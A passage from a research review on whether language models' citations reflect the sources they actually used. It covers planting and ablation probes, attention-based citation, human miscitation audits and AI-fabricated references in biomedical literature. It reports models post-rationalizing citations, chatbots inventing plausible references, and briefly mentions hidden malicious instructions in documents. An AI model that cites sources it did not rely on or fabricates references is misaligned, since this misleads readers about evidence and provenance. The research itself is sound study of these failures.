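*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) is a better template for comparing the two orders, although it compares inline citation with and without later repairs instead. It used the same 4B model, search method and frozen collection of 1,062 documents throughout, and compared results task by task over 63 tasks. The judge came from a different model family than the tool that repaired the citations, so the tool did not grade its own repairs.

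Repairing citations after writing raised the share of cited claims that their sources supported, but the system also cited fewer of the reference papers. The product of these two measures stayed near 0.19 with or without repairs. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400 had a clearer effect, raising support from 45% to 58%.

### An experiment that would isolate timing

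A good experiment would vary the arrival of the sources and the placing of the markers separately. The same model could answer the same questions in four conditions, with one frozen collection of documents:

1. **Memory, late markers.** The model answers from memory, and then adds citations in a second pass.
2. **Sources, late markers.** The model receives retrieved passages and answers without citing. It then adds citations in the same kind of second pass.
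3. **Sources, inline markers.** The model receives the same passages and cites as it writes.
4. **Inline text, new markers.** Software removes the markers from the answers in condition 3, and the model adds new ones in a second pass.

Conditions 3 and 4 have exactly the same words, so any difference in support comes from how the model assigned the markers. Comparing 2 with 4 shows whether asking for inline citations changes what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues have a simple measure for the cost of such a change, the correctness ratio:

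CR = C / C₀ × 100%

Here C is the score for answers written with citations, and C₀ is the score for answers written without them. GPT-4o's ratio in the tests was 89%.

Comparing 1 with 2 shows the effect of having sources while writing. The second pass should choose from the same passages in both. A separate run could allow a new search for every claim, which would show how much of post hoc citation's performance comes from the extra searches.

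The search method also has to stay the same. In a test in *MedCite*, keyword search gave a citation recall of 78%, and embedding search gave 66%. For a claim about chlorotoxin, the embedding search had returned a document on calitoxin, a different toxin. The amount of each source shown to the model and the size of the block it can cite must match too, since Wang and colleagues found that block size alone could change citation quality by as much as 338% on an individual task. Every condition should have the same limit on citations per claim and the same freedom to leave a claim uncited. Either all conditions or none should include an entailment check.

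Computation is harder to equalize, because a second pass gives the model another attempt. On ALCE's ASQA dataset, generating four answers and keeping the one with the best citation recall raised ChatGPT's recall from 73.6% to 84.8% without changing the order. An experiment could allow the inline condition a similar number of extra samples and report results with and without them.

Human judges, or a judge model that no condition uses, should then assess support. Coverage should be the share of claims that have a supporting source, counting only claims that need one. The researchers would measure the truth of the claims and agreement with any reference list, and report each separately. To measure causal faithfulness, they could edit a value in the passages and see whether the claim changes, as Abbas and colleagues did. They would have to change every copy of the value. Abbas and colleagues'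 first attempt missed some copies in passage titles, which put one model's share of claims from memory at 22.3% instead of 15.7%.

Detecting a difference between 75% and 80% of claims being supported by their sources would take roughly 1,100 independent claims per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Claims in the same answer tend to be supported or unsupported together, which raises the number needed, but comparing the conditions question by question lowers it. The experiment would also need to include both small and large models, because the better order may depend on model size.

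## Tests of whether the cited source was used

Researchers test whether a source influenced a claim by changing what the model reads and running it again, or by examining its internal state while it writes.

### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues built their test for post-rationalization on the idea that a few stray words in an irrelevant passage shouldn't change which passage a model cites. It has these steps:

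1. A model answers a question from retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and add them to a passage that the model didn't cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a 104B-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The copied words were mostly short phrases such as "Emperor penguin". Adding that phrase to a passage gives a reader no information about penguins, so they took a new citation to the passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

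When the words were added to random documents, the model cited 12% of those documents (116 of 936). It cited 57% of the documents that it had judged relevant but not cited the first time, and 55% of those it had cited for something else. These percentages appear to count only the reruns in which the model made the original statement again, which it did 63% to 70% of the time.

The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited after the researchers planted words in them to attract a citation. The researchers chose only documents that the model had not cited in its original answers, so the probe doesn't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The probe can also miss post-rationalization. If a model recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany, cites a passage that agrees, and keeps citing that passage after the researchers plant words in another document,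 it passes the test.

The broader interpretation began with the paper's own abstract, which reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. Abbas and colleagues also describe the result as post-rationalization in 12% to 57% of citations, but they add that the 57% figure comes from a condition designed to provoke the behavior.

A moved citation is also hard to interpret, because planting text changes the document and the model may arrive at its second answer differently from its first. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the model arrives at both answers in the same way, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

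### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the probe in September 2026 with a smaller model and a control. A raw rate includes any citations that the passage would have received without the planted words, so they ran the same prompt without those words and subtracted the result:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The researchers' base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence in its answer and planted them in a passage. They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original sentence and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

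In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The cartoon passage in this example also mentions the Joker, so with the planted words at the end, a lenient reader could almost piece the claim together from it. Khan and Bhuyan note that citing the planted words could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check a sample of the moved citations by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

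The control rate depends on where the words go:

- **A relevant passage that the model didn't cite.** The control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model, which always picks its most likely next token, repeats its original answer.
- **A passage from a different question.** This replaces one of the original passages, so the researchers had to measure the control. Without planted words, the models cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.
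- **A passage that the model cited for something else.** The control rate is 100% if any citation of the passage counts.

To see why the last figure is 100%, suppose an answer cites passage 2 for a film's release date and passage 3 for its director. The researchers plant words about the director in passage 2. Without those words, the model still cites passage 2 for the release date, so the control rate is 100% if any citation to passage 2 counts. Counting this way, Khan and Bhuyan got rates of 79% to 90% with the planted words, which is 10 to 21 percentage points below the control.

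Counting only citations for the sentence that had supplied the words gave an attributable rate of 11% to 20%, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. This criticism may not apply to the 55% for Command R+, since Wallat and colleagues say they checked for citations of the same statement.

Khan and Bhuyan's main results are for relevant passages that the model hadn't cited. They tested the base model and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching the correct answer:

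| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and the last uses other web text. The paper's abstract says that roughly one in seven citations in the Wikipedia results is unfaithful. This rate was also measured under planting, so it doesn't show how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. Across the three Wikipedia datasets, 145 of 1,123 citations moved for the base model, which is closer to one in eight.

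The control rate for relevant uncited passages is zero, so subtracting it doesn't explain the difference between 57% and 14%. Both experiments used Natural Questions, but they differ in their models, their search methods and how they choose the planted words. Wallat and colleagues also excluded reruns in which the original statement didn't reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan scored every case.

The difference in citation rules may matter most. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so it can add the altered document and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan's models could cite only one passage per sentence, so the altered passage could be cited only by replacing the original. Their experiment is therefore a useful variant of the probe but not an exact repeat.

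None of the agents improved on the base model by a statistically significant amount. The only significant change was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. This isn't very surprising, because the rewards didn't depend on whether a citation pointed to the passage the agent had used.

However, the study could reliably detect only changes of at least about seven percentage points. On Natural Questions, a drop that large would halve the base model's rate, so the study could have missed a smaller improvement. All the models had only 7B parameters, and the agents had to work from fixed passages instead of searching as they had been trained to do. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model.

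Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the probe to the training reward, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. But their planted words always come at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases there, without getting better at citing what it used.

### Removing the source

Another approach is to remove a source and see whether the model would still write the same thing. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the text given to a model into sentences and removed random sets of them. After each removal, they calculated the probability p that the model would produce its original statement. They then fitted a simple formula to the results:

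log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is still in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i raises the chance of the statement. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to identify which two of the text's 98 sentences were mainly responsible.

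This method measures influence, which can differ from support. Suppose a sentence in the source reports that a drug helped 3 of 10 patients, and the model writes that it helped 30 patients. Removing that sentence would make the model much less likely to write the claim, so the method would identify the sentence as the source, even though it doesn't support the claim.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the sentences that had most influenced its own answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. This was a better check of the answer's accuracy than giving the model the whole text. Finding the most influential sentences also helped to detect malicious instructions hidden in a document. When such an instruction changed the answer, it was the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

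Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal to choose better citations. For a statement r, the full text C and a set of cited sentences E, they calculate two quantities:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the model needs the cited sentences to produce the statement, and the hold is high if those sentences are enough by themselves. Adding them cancels the terms for the full text:

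reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Chuang and colleagues applied this to LongCite-8B, the model fine-tuned to cite as it writes. For each finished statement, the model generated up to ten alternative citations and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised its average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on the better citations and then repeating the selection raised it to 79.1.

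The F1 scores measure support, as judged by GPT-4o, while the reward measures only influence. Improving influence therefore also improved support, at least for questions about long documents. ContextCite's results also suggest that the two are linked. Citing the sentences it found most influential, with 256 removals per statement, gave Llama 3.1 8B a citation F1 of 68.9, compared with 19.7 when researchers prompted the model to cite.

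Tests that remove a source can miss its influence when another source contains the same information. If two pages give the same date, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so testing one page at a time would wrongly suggest that neither had any influence. ContextCite partly avoids this because its random removals sometimes take out both pages. SelfCite removes all the cited sentences together, but a copy that the model didn't cite can still keep the probability of the answer high.

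*ProvenAI* uses a cruder version of the test that removes one document at a time and compares the new answer and citations with the old ones. It reports results for only one example, because running the test on all 7,405 questions would have taken too much computation. In that example, one cited source had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. But any rewording counts as a change, and the threshold for influence is usually the median score, so about half of the documents count as influential by design.

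### Tracing the decision to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss searched Llama 3.1 8B for the parts that determine whether it adds a citation. They asked it each simple factual question twice, once with a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant document. They instructed the model in the prompt to cite a document only if it was relevant.

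They then copied internal activations, the numbers that parts of the network compute, from one run into the other. After each swap, they measured the change in how likely the model was to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence. They scaled the result so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant the swap fully restored the citation.

Many parts of the model contributed to citing, and none controlled it alone. It was much easier to stop a citation by disrupting one part than to produce a citation by restoring one. An early step matched the name in the question to the same name in the document. The word "Uganda" in the question was identical in both runs, but swapping the model's activation at that word was enough to restore or break the citation.

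The activation at the answer word, such as "Kampala", was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a shallow process running alongside the writing of the answer may determine whether the model cites. Similarly, people can cite a paper they haven't read because its title contains the right words.

They also changed the strength of the parts they had found. Increasing it by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on the answers, so the model's citing seems at least partly separate from its answering. The same change worked less well on HotpotQA, where questions need several documents. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

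This is good evidence about what makes one small model add a citation marker, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the study didn't trace how the model produced the answer and so can't establish whether it came from the document. The irrelevant documents also appear to have been about different people and places, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would be a better test of whether the model relies on names alone.

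### Citations read from attention

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, describes a method in which a model answers a question about a long document without being told to cite. While the model writes, software records its attention, the weights that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The software uses this record to add citations to the finished answer, so the method doesn't fit neatly into either order of citing.

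The method uses only one of the model's many attention heads, which are separate sets of these weights. To choose it, the researchers look for the head whose attention most often falls on the sentence closest in meaning to the one that the model is writing. For each clause of the answer, software then adds up the head's attention to each source sentence and calculates a score:

score = a − H / log M

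Here a is the largest share of attention that any source sentence receives, H is the entropy, which measures how widely the attention spreads, and M is the number of source sentences. For example, if one of 100 sentences receives 60% of the attention and the rest is spread evenly, the score is about 0.05. If all 100 receive equal attention, the score is −0.99. The method adds a citation only if the score is above −0.7, so it leaves the clause uncited in the second case.

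Citations taken from the model's attention had F1 scores of 82.7 to 86.4 across four models, while post hoc matching with an embedding model scored 65.8 to 68.2. LongCite-8B scored 72.0 with the citations it wrote and 86.4 with citations from its attention. Its answers stayed the same because taking citations from attention doesn't affect what the model writes.

These citations are post hoc in timing, since the markers are added after the text is finished. But Wallat and colleagues' reason for calling post hoc citations unfaithful by design doesn't apply here, because the evidence for each citation comes from the writing process. SelfCite similarly reselects the citations for a finished statement according to what made the model likely to write it. An inline marker can be less connected to the writing process than either of these if the model mostly matches names.

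Attention to a sentence still doesn't prove that the sentence influenced the answer. The researchers chose the head because it tends to point to supporting sentences, so its high support score partly reflects that choice. GPT-4o judged only support, and the main experiments didn't remove the sentences that the head points to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did compare attention with the effect of removing sentences. Average attention across all heads predicted that effect almost as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B, but poorly for Phi-3-mini. A single well-chosen head might do better, but that needs testing with removals for each model.

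### When memory and source agree

Every one of these tests runs into trouble when the model already knows what the source says. Suppose it receives a passage stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and answers "Berlin" with a citation. The tests would be likely to give these results:

| Test | If the answer came from the passage | If the answer came from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plant words in another passage | The citation may stay or move | The citation may stay or move |
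| Remove the passage | The model still answers "Berlin" | The model still answers "Berlin" |
| Change "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the passage | The model answers "Bonn", or "Berlin" if it rejects the change | The model answers "Berlin" |
| Record attention | Attention probably falls on the passage | Attention may still fall on the passage |

Removing the passage fails as a test when the model has also memorized the fact, because researchers can't delete that memory from the prompt. For example, the probability of "Berlin" might be 99% with the passage and 98% without it, a drop of about 0.01 on the log scale that SelfCite uses. For an obscure fact, the probability might fall from 95% to 1%, a drop of about 4.6. The model could have relied on the passage equally in both cases, and the drops would still differ because without the passage it would probably still produce "Berlin" but not the obscure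 fact.

Abbas and colleagues changed dates and other numbers in the passages, then tested whether other methods could identify the claims they had labeled as coming from the model's memory. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, though that test included only 35 claims from memory. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models.

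The best methods compared the model's predictions at the exact position of the number with and without the passages, and scored about 0.79 on average. But they mostly detected what the model knew rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet when given altered passages, it followed them for 191 of those. Among claims the model already knew, the score fell to 0.65. Even at its best, the detector was right in only 45% of the cases it flagged.

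Checks of support did no better than chance in the same experiment. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This explains the result well for ordinary answers, but not for the edited ones. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so claims made from memory no longer had support. The entailment models missed a wrong number that a careful reader would have noticed.

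Changing the passage is the most informative of these tests, but it creates a conflict where the passage and the model's prior knowledge had agreed, and the result depends on how believable the change is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Part of the increase is appropriate, since a model should be less likely to follow a passage that is wrong by a century.

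The labels were harder to interpret for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. In about a quarter of cases, its answer included the altered number, the number from its memory and an objection to the source. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages because they included the altered number. Without them, the model's rate of claims from memory would rise from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The tests are much easier to interpret when the model can't answer from memory. If a model correctly gives the notice period in a private contract that it couldn't have seen in training, but can't once the clause is removed, it almost certainly took the answer from that clause. When a model names the capital of Germany, either the cited passage or memory would have been enough, and it may have used both.

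## How often human authors misreport their sources

Auditors have compared medical authors' claims with their cited sources since the 1980s. The first such audit was probably De Lacey, Record and Wade's *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?* (1985). They took the first 1984 issue of each of six journals, including the *British Medical Journal*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and marked every passage that quoted, summarized or referred to someone else's work. They picked 50 of these passages at random from each issue and compared them with the sources, passing the most specialized ones to experts.

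Authors misreported the source in 45 of the 300 cases (15%), and the rate for individual journals ranged from 10% to 20%. Bibliographic mistakes were more common, at 24%.

### Major, minor and secondary errors

The audit graded each quotation error as trivial, slightly misleading or seriously misleading. These are some of the examples:

| What the author wrote | What the source reported | Grade |
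|---|---|---|
| The study had 42 patients | 42 abscesses in 40 patients | Trivial |
| Eating less to lose weight lowers blood pressure in most obese patients with hypertension | The patients ate less and also cut down on salt | Slightly misleading |
| Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span | One of the two cited papers was about brain injury and didn't mention the syndrome | Seriously misleading |

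Later auditors mostly use two grades. A major error means that the source fails to support the claim or contradicts it. This roughly matches "seriously misleading", which applied to 6.3% of the 300 passages. A minor error is an inaccuracy that doesn't undermine the main point, and this grade usually includes trivial errors.

Some errors fit neither grade well, such as when the main point holds for one group of patients but is badly wrong for another. One author wrote that mortality from liver abscesses fell to 8% in patients who received antibiotics and adequate drainage. The source gave that figure only for patients with a single abscess. Among patients with several abscesses who had the same treatment, 71% died.

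Second-hand citations can lose important details. In one example from de Lacey and colleagues, an author wrote that an estimated 6–9% of all preschool children poisoned themselves in the mid-1960s. The cited paper was published in 1965, but its figure came from an older study of children aged one to four in a single urban population in 1957–58.

The audit found that 17 of the 300 passages cited something other than the original source, and it counted these separately from the misquotations. Other auditors count them as minor errors, arguing that readers can't find the claim in its original form, that the wrong researchers get the credit, and that secondary quotations are often inaccurate.

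### Why the estimate fell without authors improving

Many audits followed, mostly of journals in a single medical specialty, and three reviews have pooled them. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, estimated that a quarter of references had an error. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, arrived at a much lower figure from a smaller set of audits. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, then updated their own review with newer audits, bringing the total to about 32,000 quotations:

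| Review | Audits | Error rate (95% confidence interval) | Errors divided by | Secondary quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | 25.4% (19.5–32.4%) | Mostly references | Included where the audits counted them |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | 14.5% (10.5–18.6%) | Quotations | Excluded where possible |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | 16.9% (14.1–20.0%) | Quotations | Included |

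The difference comes mainly from the denominator. A "quotation" is any place in the text where an author cites a source for something, and authors often cite the same source several times. Suppose a paper lists 100 references, cites them 166 times and misreports them 24 times. The error rate is 24% per reference but 14.5% per quotation. Only the second is the chance that a given citation in the text is wrong.

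Mogull found that most audits had divided the number of errors by the number of references and called the result a percentage. The 15 audits found 804 errors among 3,337 references, a ratio of 0.241. Most of the audits didn't report how many quotations they had checked, so Mogull used the average from four that did, 1.66 quotations per reference, to estimate a total of about 5,535 quotations and an error rate of 14.5%.

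Baethge and Jergas made a similar adjustment to 22 of their 46 audits, using 1.56 quotations per reference. When they applied it to the 28 audits from their 2015 review, the estimate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%, almost exactly the new overall figure.

The adjustment may lower the error rate too much, however. It is right for an audit that checked every quotation of each reference, but some audits counted only one quotation per reference. In an ophthalmology audit that Mogull includes, the researchers reported only the first quotation of each of 200 references and found 50 errors, a rate of 25%. The adjustment divides those 50 errors by an assumed 332 quotations, which lowers the rate to 15.1%.

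In the 2025 review, the error rate was 12.7% in the audits that needed the adjustment and 21.5% in those that didn't. Baethge and Jergas take this as a sign that their overall estimate is conservative. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 roughly undoes the adjustment and gives about 20%, close to the rate in the other group. The two groups contain different audits, so the match could be a coincidence, but the true average may well be closer to 20% than to 17%.

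The review found no trend in quotations published between 1984 and 2022. The estimated slope was −0.002 per year on the log-odds scale, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.02. For an error rate starting at 17%, the ends of that interval correspond to a fall to about 13% or a rise to about 20% over ten years, so we can rule out a large improvement but not a modest one.

About half of the errors are major. The 2025 estimates are 8.0% for major errors, 7.8% for minor errors and 5.3% for secondary quotations. These add up to more than the overall rate of 16.9% because they come from different sets of audits, and only 18 of the 46 audits reported secondary quotations.

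### How much audits differ

The confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0% is for the average across all audits. The rate in a new audit could easily fall outside it, because the journals, the auditors and their standards all differ. Baethge and Jergas also give a 95% prediction interval of 5% to 46%, which is the expected range for the rate in a new audit of this kind.

The calculation uses log odds. The average of 16.9% is −1.59 on this scale, and the standard deviation for a new audit, which is mostly real variation between audits, is about 0.71. Going two standard deviations either way gives:

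ln(0.169 / 0.831) ± 2 × 0.71 ≈ −1.59 ± 1.42

Converted back to percentages, the range runs from about 5% to 46%. An audit that found errors in 10% of citations would be unremarkable, and so would one that found them in 35%, so a single audit is a poor baseline.

Comparisons between medical specialties are also unreliable. In Mogull's recalculation, error rates ranged from 4.1% in a psychiatry audit to 34.2% in an orthopedics audit. But a second orthopedics audit found 17.9% about a year later, in a sample that included some of the same journals. The two audits gave similar rates for the journals they shared, so Mogull suspects that the choice of the other journals explains the gap. Journals with higher impact factors had somewhat fewer errors, but the correlation (−0.25) was too weak for readers to infer much from a journal's prestige.

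Some of the variation comes from the auditors' judgment. Seven of the 46 audits reported agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.73, and the range was 0.61 to 0.96. If two auditors each mark 17% of quotations as wrong, they will agree on about 72% of quotations by chance. A kappa of 0.73 means they actually agree on about 92%. Of the 17 errors that each finds in 100 quotations, about 13 are the same.

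That is good agreement, but it is probably worse for minor errors. Jergas and Baethge found only one audit that reported kappa separately by severity, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26. The rate of major errors is therefore safer to use in comparisons.

Most of the errors matter to the papers that contain them. According to Baethge and Jergas, a 2020 audit by Baethge rated 21% of wrong quotations as highly important to the paper's message, 74% as moderately important and 5% as negligible. A paper's conclusions can still be right when a quotation in it is wrong. The audits don't cover claims that lacked a needed citation, or authors who cite only the studies that agree with them.

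### Outside medicine

Fewer people have audited other fields, but the rates look similar. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations in prominent general science journals and found errors in 25%. Peoples, Østbye and Yan (2023), in the *BMJ*, also put the rate in the general scientific literature at up to 25%.

*The Problem of Miscitation in Psychological Science* (Cobb et al., 2024) checked more than 3,000 claims in leading psychology journals. About 19% misreported the cited work. Roughly half of those left out an important nuance, and the rest got the findings wrong altogether.

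The closest match for ecology is an audit titled *One in Four Citations in Marine Biology Papers Is Inappropriate* (Todd and colleagues, 2010). That fraction includes citations with ambiguous support and citations of secondary sources, as well as plain errors.

Even people who care about this problem can misreport it. *The handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought* (Schneider, 2025) quotes a speech by Holden Thorp, editor of *Science*, who said that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the findings of the cited paper. It then links to the 2025 meta-analysis. If that was Thorp's source, he misreported it, because the meta-analysis covers only medicine and its 17% includes trivial errors and secondary quotations.

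### Citing without reading

A human author's citation can also lack causal faithfulness, because the author may never have read the source or may have read it only after making up their mind. The source may still support the claim, so an audit that checks only for support can't detect this.

Copied mistakes offer some evidence of misreporting. De Lacey and colleagues retell the story of an 1887 Czech paper whose title began "O uplavici" ("On dysentery"). Someone abstracting the paper mistook these words for the author's name, and "Uplavici, O." stayed in the literature for about 50 years. In 1910, an American indexer credited this nonexistent author with a doctorate.

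*Read Before You Cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) examined about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper, of which 196 contained a misprint in the bibliographic details. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Seventy-eight people are very unlikely to have made the same slip independently, so most of them must have copied the reference from somewhere else.

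Suppose that everyone who introduced a new misprint had the paper in front of them, and that everyone who repeated one had copied it without reading the paper. If D is the number of different misprints and T is the total number, the share R of citing authors who read the paper is roughly:

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 23%

Some of the new misprints probably arose when people copied references, so the true share would be lower. Simkin and Roychowdhury allowed for this in a fuller model and concluded that only about 20% of citing authors had read the paper.

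The method's weak point is its assumption that anyone who copies a reference hasn't read the paper. An author can read a paper carefully and still copy its page numbers from another paper's reference list, because that is quicker than finding the title page. If a database contains the misprint, authors will repeat it whether or not they have read the paper. The method also assumes that authors whose references contain misprints read as much as everyone else, but authors who type carelessly may well read carelessly too. The 20% is therefore better evidence of how many authors took the details from the paper itself than of how many read it.

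The preschool poisoning example is more direct evidence because the mistake was in the content. The author repeated the wrong date and population from the intermediate paper, and de Lacey and colleagues concluded that errors like this seemed to happen because the author hadn't read the original. But an auditor can detect copying this way only when the intermediate source introduced a mistake.

Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *How Status of Research Papers Affects the Way They Are Read and Cited*, surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 randomly chosen references from their own papers. Respondents reported that 54% of the references had little or no influence on them. The most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to be reported as a substantial influence.

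The survey asked about influence on the authors' work, while causal faithfulness concerns a particular claim, so the 54% figure isn't the share of human citations that are post-rationalized. An author might look up a disease's prevalence in a paper and cite it for that number, but could reasonably report that the paper had little influence on the research. Authors may also misremember, or be reluctant to admit that they included a reference for show. Still, the survey makes it hard to hold that a human citation normally identifies the origin of an idea, and AI systems shouldn't be compared with a standard that people don't meet.

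### Fabricated references since 2023

An author who cites a paper that doesn't exist can't have read it. Such references used to be rare in journals but have become much more common since 2023, as researchers have begun to write with AI.

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, nearly published a reference that didn't exist. Topaz told the Chinese reporter 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机*, 2026) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all of the references because chatbots were known to invent them. A journal editor still found a fake one that the chatbot had added.

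*Fabricated citations*, a research letter in the *Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026), reports the audit behind most of that year's news stories on the subject. The audit covered 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a US biomedical archive. Those papers contained about 125.6 million references. Software checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each paper it lists. A language model helped to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles.

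The audit flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated, as The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
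| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Most of these papers had only one or two fabricated references, but 246 had three or more. In the worst case that Topaz described to 林, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked in a 2025 paper on surgery were fabricated. The fabricated references fit the topic, had plausible dates and named real experts in the field. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, about 57% more than the 10.6 in other papers. Reviews' longer reference lists may explain part of the difference, but the higher rate is a particular worry because clinical guidelines often draw on reviews.

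The audit almost certainly missed many fabricated references. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could be in the sample only if it carried another paper's identifier. The audit left out the 23% of references without an identifier, where we would expect most fabrications to be. Human reviewers checked a sample of the results, and Topaz puts the system's accuracy at 91%. But according to Practical Neurology, this check estimated only precision (the share of flagged references that were fabricated), not how many fabrications the system missed.

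Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and got much higher rates. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and three preprint archives, and searched for each title in two large databases of academic papers. They removed references to non-academic sources, cleaned up the remaining titles, and searched Google Scholar for any they still hadn't found.

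Some real papers always fail a search like this, because of garbled titles or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't label any individual reference as fabricated. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that as the normal failure rate and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

| Archive | Main subjects | Excess of references to titles that can't be found |
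|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% |

They estimate that the four archives took in about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

For PubMed Central, the excess is about 1 reference in 370. Topaz told 林 that the rate in early 2026 was 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 1 reference in 6,900, a difference of almost 20 times. The requirement for a PubMed identifier probably explains much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues' figure could also be somewhat too high if authors have begun citing more real works that the databases don't list. But they count a title as real if several papers cite it, so they miss any fabricated reference that has already spread. The real rate in biomedicine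 is probably between the two estimates, and closer to Zhao and colleagues'.

Both audits found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues note that a biomedical paper takes roughly 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, which fits authors taking up chatbots during 2023. Zhao and colleagues also found more of the missing titles in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI. This is good evidence that AI is the main cause, though it is only a correlation. Topaz and colleagues couldn't determine the cause, and they list paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possibilities.

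The fabricated references are spread thinly over many papers, so blocking a few bad authors wouldn't solve the problem. Editors and reviewers also miss most of them. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing references they couldn't find, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still in the published version.

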